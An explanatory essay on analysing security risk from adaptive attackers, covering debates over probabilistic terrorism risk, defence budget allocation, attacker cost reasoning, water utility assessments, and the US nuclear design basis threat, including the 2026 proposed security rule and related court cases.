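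In an invented example, two depots hold equally valuable equipment. At the depot with steady protection, an attack always has a 0.6 chance of success. At the depot with part-time guards, the chance is 0.1 when they are on duty and 0.9 when they are not, and they are on duty half the time, so the average is 0.5. If both depots are equally likely to be attacked, a risk formula that uses these averages ranks the one with steady protection as the greater risk. But an attacker who watches the depot with part-time guards and waits until they are off duty has a 0.9 chance of success there.

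Cox recommended instead two-level models, in which the "defender predicts attacker's best response to defender's own actions" and then chooses a defence with that response in mind (quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*). The calculation for the two pumping stations is a very small model of this kind.

In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic assessment of terrorism risk, calling expected consequences a useful first indicator of that risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether the subject is terrorism, natural hazards or engineered systems. They also complained that their critics relied on toy examples, which didn't show that the alternatives would work for full-scale terrorism analysis.

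In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied with more small examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and picks the middle one. Any ranking the experts produce will then be wrong. In another example, an unsure attacker tries whatever the experts rate as most likely to succeed, so any ranking comes true, even a random one.

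Secrecy would prevent both problems, but Brown and Cox argue that even a secret assessment can mislead, because the attacker may learn things that the defender doesn't know. In their main example, an attacker has two plans. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has 60 per cent, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so a conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends defending only against that plan.

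That advice is right if the attacker can't learn any more before choosing. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work, and will switch to plan A if it wouldn't. Spending everything on protection against plan B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing it between the two plans saves 576,000. The table gives expected deaths in three cases under the same assumptions. In the last case, the attacker chooses plan A if both plans would work.

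| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender divides the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether plan B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can limit the worst outcome by dividing the protection. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of hedging, but in this example it adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing useful.

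In this example, researching both plans helps the attacker. An attacker who can do so will sometimes find that neither plan would work and stay at home, and so attacks only 72 per cent of the time, but always succeeds. An attacker who could learn nothing would always try plan B and succeed only 60 per cent of the time.

Past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 attacks by two groups with different levels of training:

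| Attackers | Successes with attack type A | Successes with attack type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as well as type A for each group. In the totals, type A looks four times as likely to succeed because the elite attackers mostly used it, so a defender who sees only the totals would defend against type A. If the new defences pushed everyone to type B, and each group kept its success rate with that type, the number of successes would rise from 615 to about 1,029. The example doesn't include the elite attackers' reason for preferring type A. If they had a good one, such as greater damage, they might not switch.

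Ezell and colleagues are right that a probability can take an attacker's choices into account, and Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model those choices with decision trees or games. Ezell and colleagues are also right that a toy example can't show that a method will work on a national grid, though one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The critics' case is strongest against the common practice of using experts' single estimate of the threat even after the defences have changed. Haimes (2011), in *On the Complex Quantification of Risk*, likewise assumes that a terrorist threat and the state of the targeted system depend on each other.

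### Dividing a defence budget

If attackers go wherever they can do the most damage, the defender should spend on the most attractive target until another is equally attractive. In 2007, the political scientist Robert Powell set out a general version of this rule, which is to minimise the largest payoff an attacker can expect from any target.

Suppose each unit of budget lowers an attack's chance of success at either pumping station by 0.1. The first 3.2 units should all go to the main station, which brings its expected loss down to the small station's $4.8 million. With a smaller budget, the city should give the small station no extra protection, because the attacker would strike the main station anyway.

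Beyond 3.2 units, the city has to protect both stations. To keep their expected losses equal, it should put 62.5 per cent of any further money into the small station, since the same cut in an attack's chance of success prevents less damage there. With five units, the main station gets about 3.9 and the small one about 1.1, and the expected loss is $4.125 million. Spending all five on the main station would leave the expected loss at $4.8 million. Up to 3.2 units, each unit reduces the expected loss by $1 million, but each later one reduces it by only $375,000.

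The best defence depends on what the attacker values, which may differ from what the defender values. Bier and Gutfraind give an example with three assets, worth 10, 5 and 1 to the defender but 1, 10 and 5 to the attacker. If the defender protects the first asset, the attacker destroys the second and the defender loses 5. If the defender protects the second, the attacker destroys the third and the defender loses only 1. The best defence therefore leaves the defender's most valuable asset unprotected, because the attacker values it least.

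Protecting the attacker's favourite target can also backfire. Suppose an attacker would rather destroy a monument than a waterworks, but the waterworks matters far more to the city. Guarding the monument might lead the attacker to choose the waterworks instead, leaving the city worse off. In 2007, Bier and two colleagues analysed a defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences. They found that the defender can do best by leaving a site undefended, or even by refusing a free improvement at one, to keep attackers away from another. They also found that the defender does better to make its defences public, because it can't steer an attacker who doesn't know about them.

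That advice needs reliable knowledge of what attackers want. Bier and Gutfraind use airport data to test what happens when the defender is wrong about this. The defender protects Chicago's airport because it has the most departures, but the attacker prefers cities with large populations and strikes Los Angeles, so the protection achieves nothing. A utility that left its most valuable station unprotected because it thought no attacker wanted it would be taking a much larger risk.

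Measures that cover every target avoid some of these problems. If faster police response cut the chance of success at both stations to 0.45, the expected loss would be $4.5 million. That is a smaller loss than if the main station were hardened to 0.3, even though an attack on the main station would be more likely to succeed. Bier and Gutfraind report research in which border security sometimes did better than hardening individual assets. They also report that hardening a large part of an electricity system may do little to reduce the blackout an intelligent attacker can cause.

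The damage from an attack on a network depends on how well the remaining parts function, so adding up the values of separate assets isn't enough to estimate it. Alderson (2024), in *Rethinking Vulnerability and Resilience for Critical Infrastructure*, describes models with three stages. The defender chooses what to strengthen, the attacker chooses the most damaging disruption, and the operator then runs what is left as well as possible. These models require a list of the disruptions an attacker could cause, which is a judgement about capability, but not a probability of attack. Alderson also warns that they leave out failures less severe than the worst case, and that operators' usual measures of cost may be too narrow.

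Some threat modelling for computer networks has the same weakness as a fixed probability. *Adversary-as-Agents* (Dey, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) criticises standard threat catalogues because they can't represent an attacker who shifts effort after seeing what the operator has hardened. In the paper's model of a wireless network, the attacker concentrates on functions that the network can't easily replace. The paper compares the resulting threat rankings with the disruption measured in simulations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Its rankings scored 0.34 on average, while the catalogues scored close to zero. That agreement is still modest, and the paper tests the method only against simulated attackers.

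### Attackers who count the cost and attackers who don't

A thief who finds every pumping station too well protected can turn to another crime. Whether a barrier ends an attack or only moves it elsewhere depends on what the attacker stands to gain. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, a study of decoy computer systems, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who multiplies the value of the prize by the chance of reaching it and by how genuine and useful it is likely to be, then subtracts the cost of the operation. The attack is worthwhile as long as the result is above zero.

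Suppose a criminal values access to a utility's computers at $20,000, sees a 25% chance of getting something usable, and would spend $3,000 trying, for an expected profit of $2,000. If the utility adds $2,500 to the cost of the attempt, the criminal expects to lose money and should give up. A foreign government that values the same access at $10 million would expect to gain about $2.5 million either way. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues conclude that a defender can't make an attack too expensive for an adversary on a mission, and can only hope to delay it and learn from it. They measured what their decoys cost the defender but not what they cost an attacker, so only reasoning supports this conclusion.

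The same reasoning helps to explain why most possible attacks never happen. In 2011, the security researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked why so many careless internet users come to no harm. They answered that someone who attacks people in bulk must profit on average, not just from the easiest victims. Suppose a criminal could break into one account in a thousand by learning the name of the owner's dog, and each of those accounts held $500. The criminal would gain an average of 50 cents per person researched. If finding each dog's name cost $2, the criminal would lose an average of $1.50 per person, so the thousand vulnerable accounts in every million would stay untouched.

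A designer can leave many weaknesses alone as long as attackers are motivated by profit and the attack remains expensive. Both conditions can change. New tools, for example, can make an attack cheaper. The reasoning also doesn't apply to an attacker who wants one particular victim, because $2 is a small price for learning the name of that person's dog.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the distinction to rare disasters. They are Federal Reserve researchers, and their model concerns financial firms that all rely on one AI model. An attacker can strike a single firm or the shared system. The shared system is better defended and an attack on it brings a harsher response, but the damage grows with the number of firms that use it. An attacker will prefer the shared system when that number exceeds

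K* = D / (λM) + h / M

where D is the extra cost of attacking the shared system, including the expected punishment, M is the harm to each firm that uses it, h is the harm from attacking one firm alone, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to causing harm. With invented values of 95 for D, 1 for M and 5 for h, an attacker with a λ of 1 turns to the shared system when more than 100 firms use it. For an attacker who cares a hundred times as much about harm, six firms are enough. Better protection raises D, which does a lot to discourage the first attacker and very little to discourage the second.

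Nagaraj and Lee argue from this that costs reduce the number of attacks in the middle of the distribution but not in its tail. Suppose a disruptor causes $1 billion of damage in two per cent of years, and criminals cause $10 million in each of the other years. If better protection cuts the criminals' damage to $1 million, the average yearly loss falls from about $30 million to $21 million. But the average over the worst one per cent of years is still $1 billion, because the disruptor causes all the damage in those years.

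They add that most recorded attacks were carried out by people who were after money, so the record is a poor guide to what a disruptor would do, and waiting for more data of the same kind won't fix that. The warning applies to EPA's default likelihoods, which the agency based on publicly reported incidents.

The proof assumes that protection doesn't change how often the disruptor attacks. If protection cut those attacks from two per cent of years to half a per cent, the average over the worst one per cent of years would fall by about half. Nagaraj and Lee describe state attackers as nearly insensitive to cost, which is plausible, but they call their numbers illustrative and don't estimate how real attackers respond. Their formula also shows that protection can deter an attacker who cares somewhat about cost. The argument is a good reason not to judge protection against disruptors by its success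 against thieves, but it doesn't prove that such protection is useless.

### Measuring difficulty instead of likelihood

Wallace and colleagues would have water utilities assess how difficult an attack is instead of how likely it is, because they think a utility can't know its adversary well enough to judge likelihood. After 2001, they write, the water sector borrowed the design basis threat from nuclear regulation, although utilities have no way to learn an attacker's objectives, motives and capabilities. Intelligence may arrive too late to act on, and an attacker may change plans from one day to the next.

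Their alternative builds on work at Sandia National Laboratories, where researchers had made the same replacement. Wallace and colleagues estimate difficulty by counting the layers of defence between the perimeter and the critical equipment, four at a small pumping station and six at a large plant. The outermost layer should have at least two protective measures, and each layer further in should have one more than the last, so a large plant should have at least 27 measures in total.

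A formula turns these measures into a score. A plant with the first 24 measures scores 98.66 per cent, but only 73.86 per cent if its access cards are an old type that is easy to copy. The score is useful for finding weak places and comparing ways to fix them, but it is not the percentage of attacks that would fail. Wallace and colleagues support the method with their experience of using it, not with trials against real or staged attackers.

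The method also relies on assumptions about attackers. It starts from a list of ways to attack, which includes people on foot, vehicles, boats and drones. The list omits piloted aircraft because no reasonable countermeasure exists and because Wallace and colleagues consider such attacks the federal government's responsibility. That may be sensible, but it puts an adversary out of scope. The method assumes that attackers start outside and cross the layers in order, but an employee with a key may start in the control room.

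How hard an attack is depends on the attacker's tools and skill, so anyone who leaves capability out of a score either assumes a typical attacker without saying so or treats all attackers alike.

Scoring each site separately doesn't account for substitution either. The city in the pumping-station example could keep raising the main station's score long after the attacker had lost interest in it. Brown and Cox also want to rely less on guesses about attackers, but they would measure how well the whole system keeps working or recovers after a disruption. Wallace and colleagues use the word "resilience" too, but their score mostly counts obstacles, alarms and cameras, and adding spare pumps doesn't raise it.

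Spare capacity has an advantage over obstacles when attackers can switch targets. If a reserve supply halved the loss from an attack on either station, the expected loss would fall from $8 million to $4 million, and the attacker would gain nothing by switching. The city wouldn't need to know who would attack or which station they preferred. It would still have to decide how many stations an attacker might disable at once, because a reserve large enough to replace one station may not be large enough to replace two.

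## The design basis threat for nuclear plants

Water utilities borrowed the design basis threat from nuclear regulation, where it has far more legal force. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, describes an attacker in writing, and every plant owner must show that the plant's guards, barriers and alarms would defeat that attacker. Owners must pay to protect against everything in the description, so companies, states and campaigners have argued over its contents for decades.

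### How the NRC writes the threat

The NRC sets out its design basis threats in section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1) and requires plants to defend against them "with high assurance". They apply to commercial power reactors and to the few fuel factories that hold weapons-usable material.

In March 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an audit of how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the design basis threat. NRC analysts start with intelligence on what terrorists have shown they can do, then recommend how many attackers and which weapons and vehicles the design basis threat should include. The staff collect comments, including from the nuclear industry, and then the commissioners decide. They can bind plants quickly with a non-public order and put a general version into the regulation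 later, after public comment.

Each owner then writes a security plan, a plan for responding to attacks and a training plan for guards. The NRC reviews and approves all three. A separate regulation, section 73.55, covers protective measures such as fences, searches and armed response.

The public description covers trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, may have help from an employee, and may split into several groups and use several entrances. They may arrive by land or water and may use a bomb carried by a vehicle or boat. The description also includes cyberattacks.

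The public text omits the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs. The NRC keeps those details in restricted documents and shares them with plant staff who need them, because an attacker who knew how many people a plant had prepared for could bring more. As a result, people who live near a plant know what kind of attack it should survive, but not how strong an attack.

### Mock attacks

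The NRC tests each plant about once every three years by staging an attack, known as a force-on-force exercise. A team with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach a target set, a group of equipment whose combined loss would damage the reactor core. Some of the plant's guards try to stop the team while others stay on regular duty to protect the plant. If the mock attackers win, the owner has to correct the weakness. Owners also run their own drills and exercises between NRC inspections.

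A mock attack is an artificial test because the guards know it is coming. At one of the three inspections GAO staff watched, poor secrecy about the planned scenario may have helped the guards perform better. The NRC had also tested only about a third of plants against its new, stronger design basis threat by November 2005, so GAO thought it too early to conclude that every plant could defeat it.

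A few exercises can't establish a high success rate either. A guard force that would defeat only four attacks in five still has about an even chance of winning three exercises in a row. And an exercise only tests the plant against the attacker the NRC has specified, so even a perfect record isn't evidence that the NRC chose the right one.

In April 2026 the commissioners approved changes to these tests and to security inspections generally. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the revised programme will use about half the resources it used before. Inspectors will concentrate on a plant's most important security activities instead of checking a long list of separate requirements. Plant owners will also contribute more to the exercise scenarios, though the NRC will still review and approve them. Plant staff know the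 site well and may suggest realistic attacks. But the more employees who know a scenario, the more easily it can reach the guards, a problem GAO noticed twenty years earlier.

### How the threat grew from 1977 to 2007

The NRC wrote its first design basis threat for reactors in 1977, on its own initiative. It covered individuals and groups with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information, as Judges Hall and Thomas recount in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a federal appeals court decision. The NRC promised to keep reviewing the threat and to revise it as conditions changed. The threat descriptions have been in section 73.1 since 1979.

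The NRC added vehicles to the design basis threat in 1994, after an intruder had entered a nuclear plant, terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center with a vehicle in 1993, and intelligence had shown that extremists could organise such an attack. The revised threat included a four-wheel-drive vehicle carrying attackers and their equipment, and another carrying a bomb. The NRC also required plants to install vehicle barriers. The industry objected that an older rule excused plants from defending against enemy states, but the NRC replied that building a barrier was much more practical than stopping a missile.

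Under the Atomic Energy Act, a nuclear plant must provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC can't consider cost when deciding what is adequate, but can when requiring more. The NRC described the 1994 vehicle measures as extra protection, adopted "as a matter of prudence", and so carried out a cost-benefit analysis. Owners must therefore provide adequate protection whatever it costs, but the NRC can require more only if the benefits justify the cost.

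After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued emergency orders. The order of 29 April 2003 revised the design basis threat. The details remain secret, but GAO reported that the revised threat included more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger maximum vehicle bomb.

In 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the regulation too, and listed twelve factors to consider, including suicide attacks, help from several employees, large explosives, and attacks from the water and the air. The final rule of March 2007 put requirements similar to those in the 2003 order into section 73.1. It added coordinated groups, attackers willing to die, waterborne bombs and cyberattacks, but left out attacks from the air.

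### The strongest likely attacker or the strongest beatable one

The NRC explained the scope of its 2007 rule by referring to "adversary characteristics against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". This criterion can produce a different threat model from one based on the strongest attacker that intelligence analysts think likely.

As a hypothetical example, suppose analysts conclude that a plant could plausibly face twelve attackers, but the commissioners think it reasonable to expect a private guard force to defeat only eight. If the design basis threat is defined as the strongest likely attack, the plant must prepare for twelve, and its owner needs more guards, stronger walls or help from the government. If it is defined as the strongest attack a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, the plant prepares for eight. In either case, the owner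 can truthfully say that the plant can defeat the design basis threat.

GAO concluded in its 2006 audit that the NRC's process for revising the design basis threat in 2003 created the appearance that the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the threat. GAO called the process generally logical and well defined, and the number of attackers broadly matched what the analysts had first recommended. But the NRC staff changed some other recommendations, including some about weapons, after the industry objected. NRC officials attributed those changes to further study of the intelligence, and GAO did not disprove this. GAO recommended keeping the analysts' work separate from the collection of industry comments and giving the commissioners explicit criteria for deciding what a private force could reasonably be asked to defeat.

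The NRC had deliberately avoided a precise standard to keep its flexibility. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and the state of New York then challenged the 2007 rule in court. They argued, among other things, that the "reasonably be expected" standard was new and contradicted the NRC's earlier practice.

All three judges rejected that argument. In the majority opinion, Judge Hall found that the NRC had always considered both whether a threat was credible and whether private guards could engage it, even if it had never said so in one place. Judge Thomas, who dissented on the aircraft issue, agreed that the NRC could use the standard to divide responsibility between private and public forces.

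On the court's reading, the design basis threat includes an attacker only if the attacker is credible and private guards can reasonably be asked to defeat it. New intelligence about a stronger enemy changes the design basis threat only if guards could reasonably stop that enemy. The vehicle bomb met both conditions in 1994 because terrorists had just used one and a barrier could stop it.

The challengers also suspected that "reasonable" was a way of considering cost, which the law forbids for adequate protection. They argued that any limit on the size of the guard force the NRC can demand must be based on cost. The majority answered that housing and running a private "standing army" might be infeasible for other reasons. That answer works better for weapons such as anti-aircraft missiles, which private guards can't have regardless of cost, than for the number of guards, since the main obstacle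 to hiring more is paying them.

The NRC still needs some upper limit, and it is sensible to leave some attackers to the police and the armed forces. But its criterion uses a single description for both the credible threat and the portion the owner must defeat. If the NRC first recorded the strongest credible attacker and then decided how much of that attack the owner must defeat, the remainder would be clear. Anyone could then ask which public agency had agreed to deal with it and whether that agency could arrive in time.

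### Aircraft

Attack by airliner is the best-known threat that the NRC left out of the design basis threat. Studies after 11 September found that the designers of American nuclear plants had not planned for a commercial jet crash. Many safety systems, but not all, were inside hardened structures. A crash could at worst lead to serious core damage or a meltdown, but only after several failures that depended on the particular plant.

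In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitioned the NRC to add air attack to the design basis threat. It wanted plants to build a shield of steel beams, with cables and netting between them, at a distance from the important buildings. The group called this shield "beamhenge". The attorneys general of seven states supported the petition.

In 2007 the NRC refused to add aircraft attacks to the design basis threat, arguing that the public already had adequate protection. Other federal agencies were responsible for stopping hijacked aircraft, as they were for other commercial infrastructure, and measures the NRC had ordered since 2002 would limit the damage if an aircraft got through. The NRC said its detailed studies of a few plants confirmed that an impact was unlikely to both damage a core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

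The majority in *Public Citizen v. NRC* accepted this. Judge Hall reasoned that an airliner is more like a missile than a truck. Attackers use a vehicle to get into a plant, and guards can fight the people inside it. An aircraft is itself the weapon, and it leaves no surviving crew for guards to fight. She added that there are fewer aircraft than trucks or boats, and that federal agencies watch the sky far more closely than they could watch every road. (The argument was about airliners, years before small drones began to appear over American plants.)

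Some of this reasoning is weak. A truck bomb can also leave no attackers to fight, and the usual protection against one is a barrier, which doesn't depend on guards fighting anyone. Judge Thomas asked why barriers were essential against trucks when the NRC would not even consider them against aircraft. The majority answered that the NRC had classed the 1994 barriers as extra protection, so they set no precedent for what adequate protection required. Because the NRC had found existing protection adequate, it had no duty to consider the shields further and could reject them without weighing their cost against the damage they might prevent.

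Judge Thomas's strongest objection was that every public study in the record contradicted the NRC's reassurance, including some that the NRC itself had commissioned, and that the NRC had neither rebutted nor mentioned them. The NRC also had secret studies, but the judges had not seen even a censored version of them. The public studies show that the NRC had something to explain, but they don't prove that it was wrong, because some dated from the 1970s and 1980s, before the improvements ordered after 2001.

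The majority asked whether the NRC's decision to leave out aircraft was "arbitrary and capricious", a test under which courts give an expert agency wide discretion. A mistaken decision could pass that test if it was reasonable, so the majority did not decide that leaving out aircraft was wise.

While the case was pending, the NRC took another approach. In 2009 it adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.150, that required applicants for new reactor designs to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft struck the plant. They had to show that the core would stay cool or that the containment, the strong structure around the reactor, would remain intact, according to *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (Nuclear News, 2026). They also had to consider the spent fuel pool, according to *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026), by the law firm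 Morgan Lewis. The design was supposed to provide this protection with less reliance on quick action by operators.

In its 2009 rule, the NRC asked designers to reduce the damage from an aircraft impact while the plant was still being designed, when a stronger wall or a different layout is cheapest. It classed the impact as beyond design basis, meaning more severe than the events a plant must fully withstand. Owners therefore didn't have to stop an aircraft, and the rule didn't add one to the threat that guards must defeat. This useful compromise shows that a regulator can ask for some protection against an attacker who remains out of scope.

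But the rule was also easy to remove. The NRC had described it as an improvement on adequate protection, so keeping it depended on cost. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to put expiry dates on many energy regulations. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), published on 8 April 2026, ends the aircraft requirement on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, which it can do for up to five years. The NRC must first invite public comment on the requirement's costs and benefits.

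When a commenter worried that protection would no longer be adequate, the NRC replied that it had never considered the rule necessary for adequate protection, so it did not generally need to show that protection would remain adequate without it. Plants must still have plans for coping with the loss of large areas to fire and explosion, including after an aircraft impact. Applicants must also still assess the risk of aircraft accidents near their sites. That assessment helps little against hijackers, because accidental crash rates don't predict how often somebody will aim an aircraft at a reactor.

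The NRC also argues that better airport security and hardened cockpit doors have made hijacking much less likely. The doors are a poor reason to change a decision made in 2009, because American airlines had already fitted them by 2003.

The NRC's argument about cost is stronger. In 2009 it assumed that most new plants would be large reactors with thick containments, which already resist an aircraft impact, so the main expense would be the assessment itself. Many companies now propose small or unconventional reactors that may not need such a containment for accidents, and adding protection against aircraft would cost them far more. The NRC says that these reactors' passive safety systems and smaller size partly make up for the lack of a thick containment. If so, removing the rule may reduce safety only slightly, but designers would need the assessment to find out whether a particular reactor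 has enough protection without one. The NRC did not quantify the rule's benefits in 2009, and it has promised a full cost-benefit analysis before it removes the rule.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 another executive order required the NRC to revise its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC (2026) published its proposal on 26 June 2026. The proposal still requires plants to protect against the design basis threat "as stated in § 73.1", but it changes what that protection must achieve and how.

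| | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Threat stated in section 73.1 | Threat stated in section 73.1 |
| Damage to prevent | Significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel | A release of radiation above a dose limit |
| Confidence required | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Armed responders | At least ten | No fixed minimum |
| Reliance on police for the armed response | Not a standard option | Partial or complete, if the owner chooses |
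| Tactical drills by the owner | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's participation in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |

The change in wording from "high" to "reasonable" may matter less than it seems. The NRC says its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice, and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. Neither phrase specifies a percentage. If the NRC is right, the new word changes nothing on its own, though it may help an owner argue for spending less.

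The new damage limit is a more important change. It caps the dose to a person at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area at 25 rem (250 millisieverts) over any two hours, with a similar limit farther away for the whole release. The NRC already uses these values to judge how well a design copes with accidents.

Suppose a small reactor contains so little fuel that even the complete destruction of its cooling system would expose people at the boundary to only 5 rem. The present NRC rule requires guards to stop attackers before they cause significant core damage. The proposal would keep the same description of the attackers, but the owner would no longer have to stop them from wrecking the reactor.

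Owners who choose the new approach would apply the limit by looking for "achievable target sets". A target set is achievable if the attackers in the design basis threat could disable everything in it, staff could not repair or limit the damage in time once the attackers can no longer interfere, and the loss would lead irreversibly to a release above the dose limit.

If a plant has no achievable target sets even when nobody intervenes, its owner would be exempt from the rest of section 73.55, including its requirement for an armed response. Separate rules on computer security and staff vetting would still apply. If the plant has none only because guards or operators would intervene, the owner could limit protection to ensuring that they can. A plant with achievable target sets would still need a full security programme.

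This approach has advantages. People outside a plant care about radiation, and a requirement to prevent core damage makes little sense for a reactor with no conventional core. The approach also rewards designers who make a reactor hard to sabotage, because the owner then needs fewer guards for the next sixty years. But it replaces part of a defence that inspectors can test in a mock attack with a calculation of what would happen after a real one, and if that calculation is wrong, there may be no guards to make up for the error.

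Relying on police works only if the plant's barriers hold until the police arrive, as with the pumping station's door. An owner who wants to rely entirely on police or other outside forces would first need the NRC's approval and would have to show that the plant still meets the overall standard. Such reliance might be reasonable for a small reactor whose barriers would hold for hours, but much less so for a large one where attackers could do serious damage before the police arrived.

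The NRC gives several reasons for the changes. Chairman Ho Nieh said in a press release that the agency's security rules had reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Modern sensors can detect intruders without the lighting levels and cleared strips of ground that the present rules require. Designers of new plants can plan for security from the start, which designers of existing plants did not do. The NRC also says that guard training is mature enough to need fewer drills, though it would still require each owner to hold at least one full mock attack every year. Existing plants would comply with the new rule if they kept their present protection.

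The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger nuclear security, sees the proposal as a way to save owners money. UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) quotes its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, who says the NRC would be accepting disasters worse than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. This criticism is partly right. The NRC estimates that the highest dose to anyone outside that plant was below 0.1 rem, so the proposed limit would permit doses hundreds of times higher. But the limit would be a maximum, and most successful attacks might release much less.

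Lyman also argues that local police are poor substitutes for a plant's own guards because they have other duties, may arrive late and lack the training and equipment to fight terrorists. He points out that the NRC recently abolished the security office it created after 11 September. Although the proposal may reduce protection against sabotage, UCS welcomes the part that would strengthen protection against theft of certain more highly enriched fuels, which terrorists could find useful for a weapon. Many of the new small reactors need such fuel.

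Another change concerns spent fuel in dry casks, the heavy containers that hold it after it has cooled. Some storage sites outside the protected area of an operating reactor must now defend against the design basis threat. Under the proposal, their owners could choose different security rules that do not require this. This change would reduce the number of sites that must defend against the threat without changing how the threat is defined. The NRC argues that the risk is lower at these sites because there is no working reactor and the casks are robust.

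The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers areas such as drug testing, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, or about $45 million to $52 million a year. The lower figures assume a discount rate of 7 per cent a year and the higher ones 3 per cent. Almost all of the savings would go to the industry. The NRC's summary gives no figure for any added risk of a successful attack.

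The break-even method gives a rough estimate of how much added risk would cancel the savings. If a serious release cost $100 billion, an invented figure, the savings would be worthwhile only if the changes raised the yearly chance of a release, across all American plants combined, by less than about one in 2,000. Someone who thinks the present guards deter or defeat very few real attacks could easily believe the increase would be that small, but someone who thinks the guards are the main reason nobody has tried could not. As with counter-terrorism spending, the record of past attacks can't show which view is right.

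The proposal is not yet in force. The NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) gave the public more time to comment after the original deadline of 27 July. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that NRC officials said in March that they expected to finish the rules under the executive order by its deadline of 23 November. Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reported that the first major change to reactor regulations under that order came in late October, but that change concerned the evidence that companies can use in licence applications. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final security rule by early December 2026, so plants still need ten armed responders and "high assurance".

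## Why foreign militaries are usually left out, and who carries that risk

Reactor owners who must be able to defeat the design basis threat don't have to be able to defeat an army. American owners have had this exemption in writing since 1967, as a result of a dispute about Cuba. Most owners of dams, power stations and data centres rely on the same idea without a written rule.

### The Turkey Point case

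Early in 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami lawyer, asked to take part in the hearing because he feared "a bombing attack against them from Cuba", according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). He argued that the chance of an attack in 1967 mattered less than the chance between 1970 and 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running.

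The hearing board admitted Siegel and asked the AEC whether to consider enemy action. Six days later the AEC told the board not to, because the AEC had already approved a draft rule on the subject. When Siegel tried to question witnesses about enemy attack, the board stopped him.

The AEC adopted the rule that September, and it remains in force as 10 CFR 50.13. Under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), applicants need no "design features or other measures" specifically to protect against attacks or sabotage by the country's enemies, which can be private people as well as foreign states, or against the effects of America's own defence weapons. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007) extends the exemption to newer types of licence and to standard reactor designs.

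Siegel, representing himself, challenged both the construction permits and the rule. The AEC gave three reasons for leaving enemy attack out:

- Nobody could predict the form of an enemy attack accurately or design a civilian plant to withstand it.
- By settled tradition the military deals with such attacks, and all citizens share the burden.
- Much of the relevant information was secret, and a public hearing was the wrong place to discuss the rest.

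In August 1968 three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the AEC. They said that owners would otherwise have to prove their plants safe from foreign attack for as long as the plants existed. The AEC had in effect decided that this would, in the court's words, "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy. The judges held that Congress had given the AEC the power to make that decision. As in the later aircraft case, they didn't have to decide whether the decision was wise.

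### Designing against a modern arsenal

The AEC's first reason is sound if an owner has to withstand everything a foreign state could use, because a thicker wall is expensive and a country with an air force can respond with a heavier weapon. But few attackers use their whole arsenal. An affordable screen may stop a small drone even if it is useless against a large missile. The AEC's argument therefore justifies an upper limit on what owners must resist, but not ignoring every weapon below that limit because a foreign government might use it.

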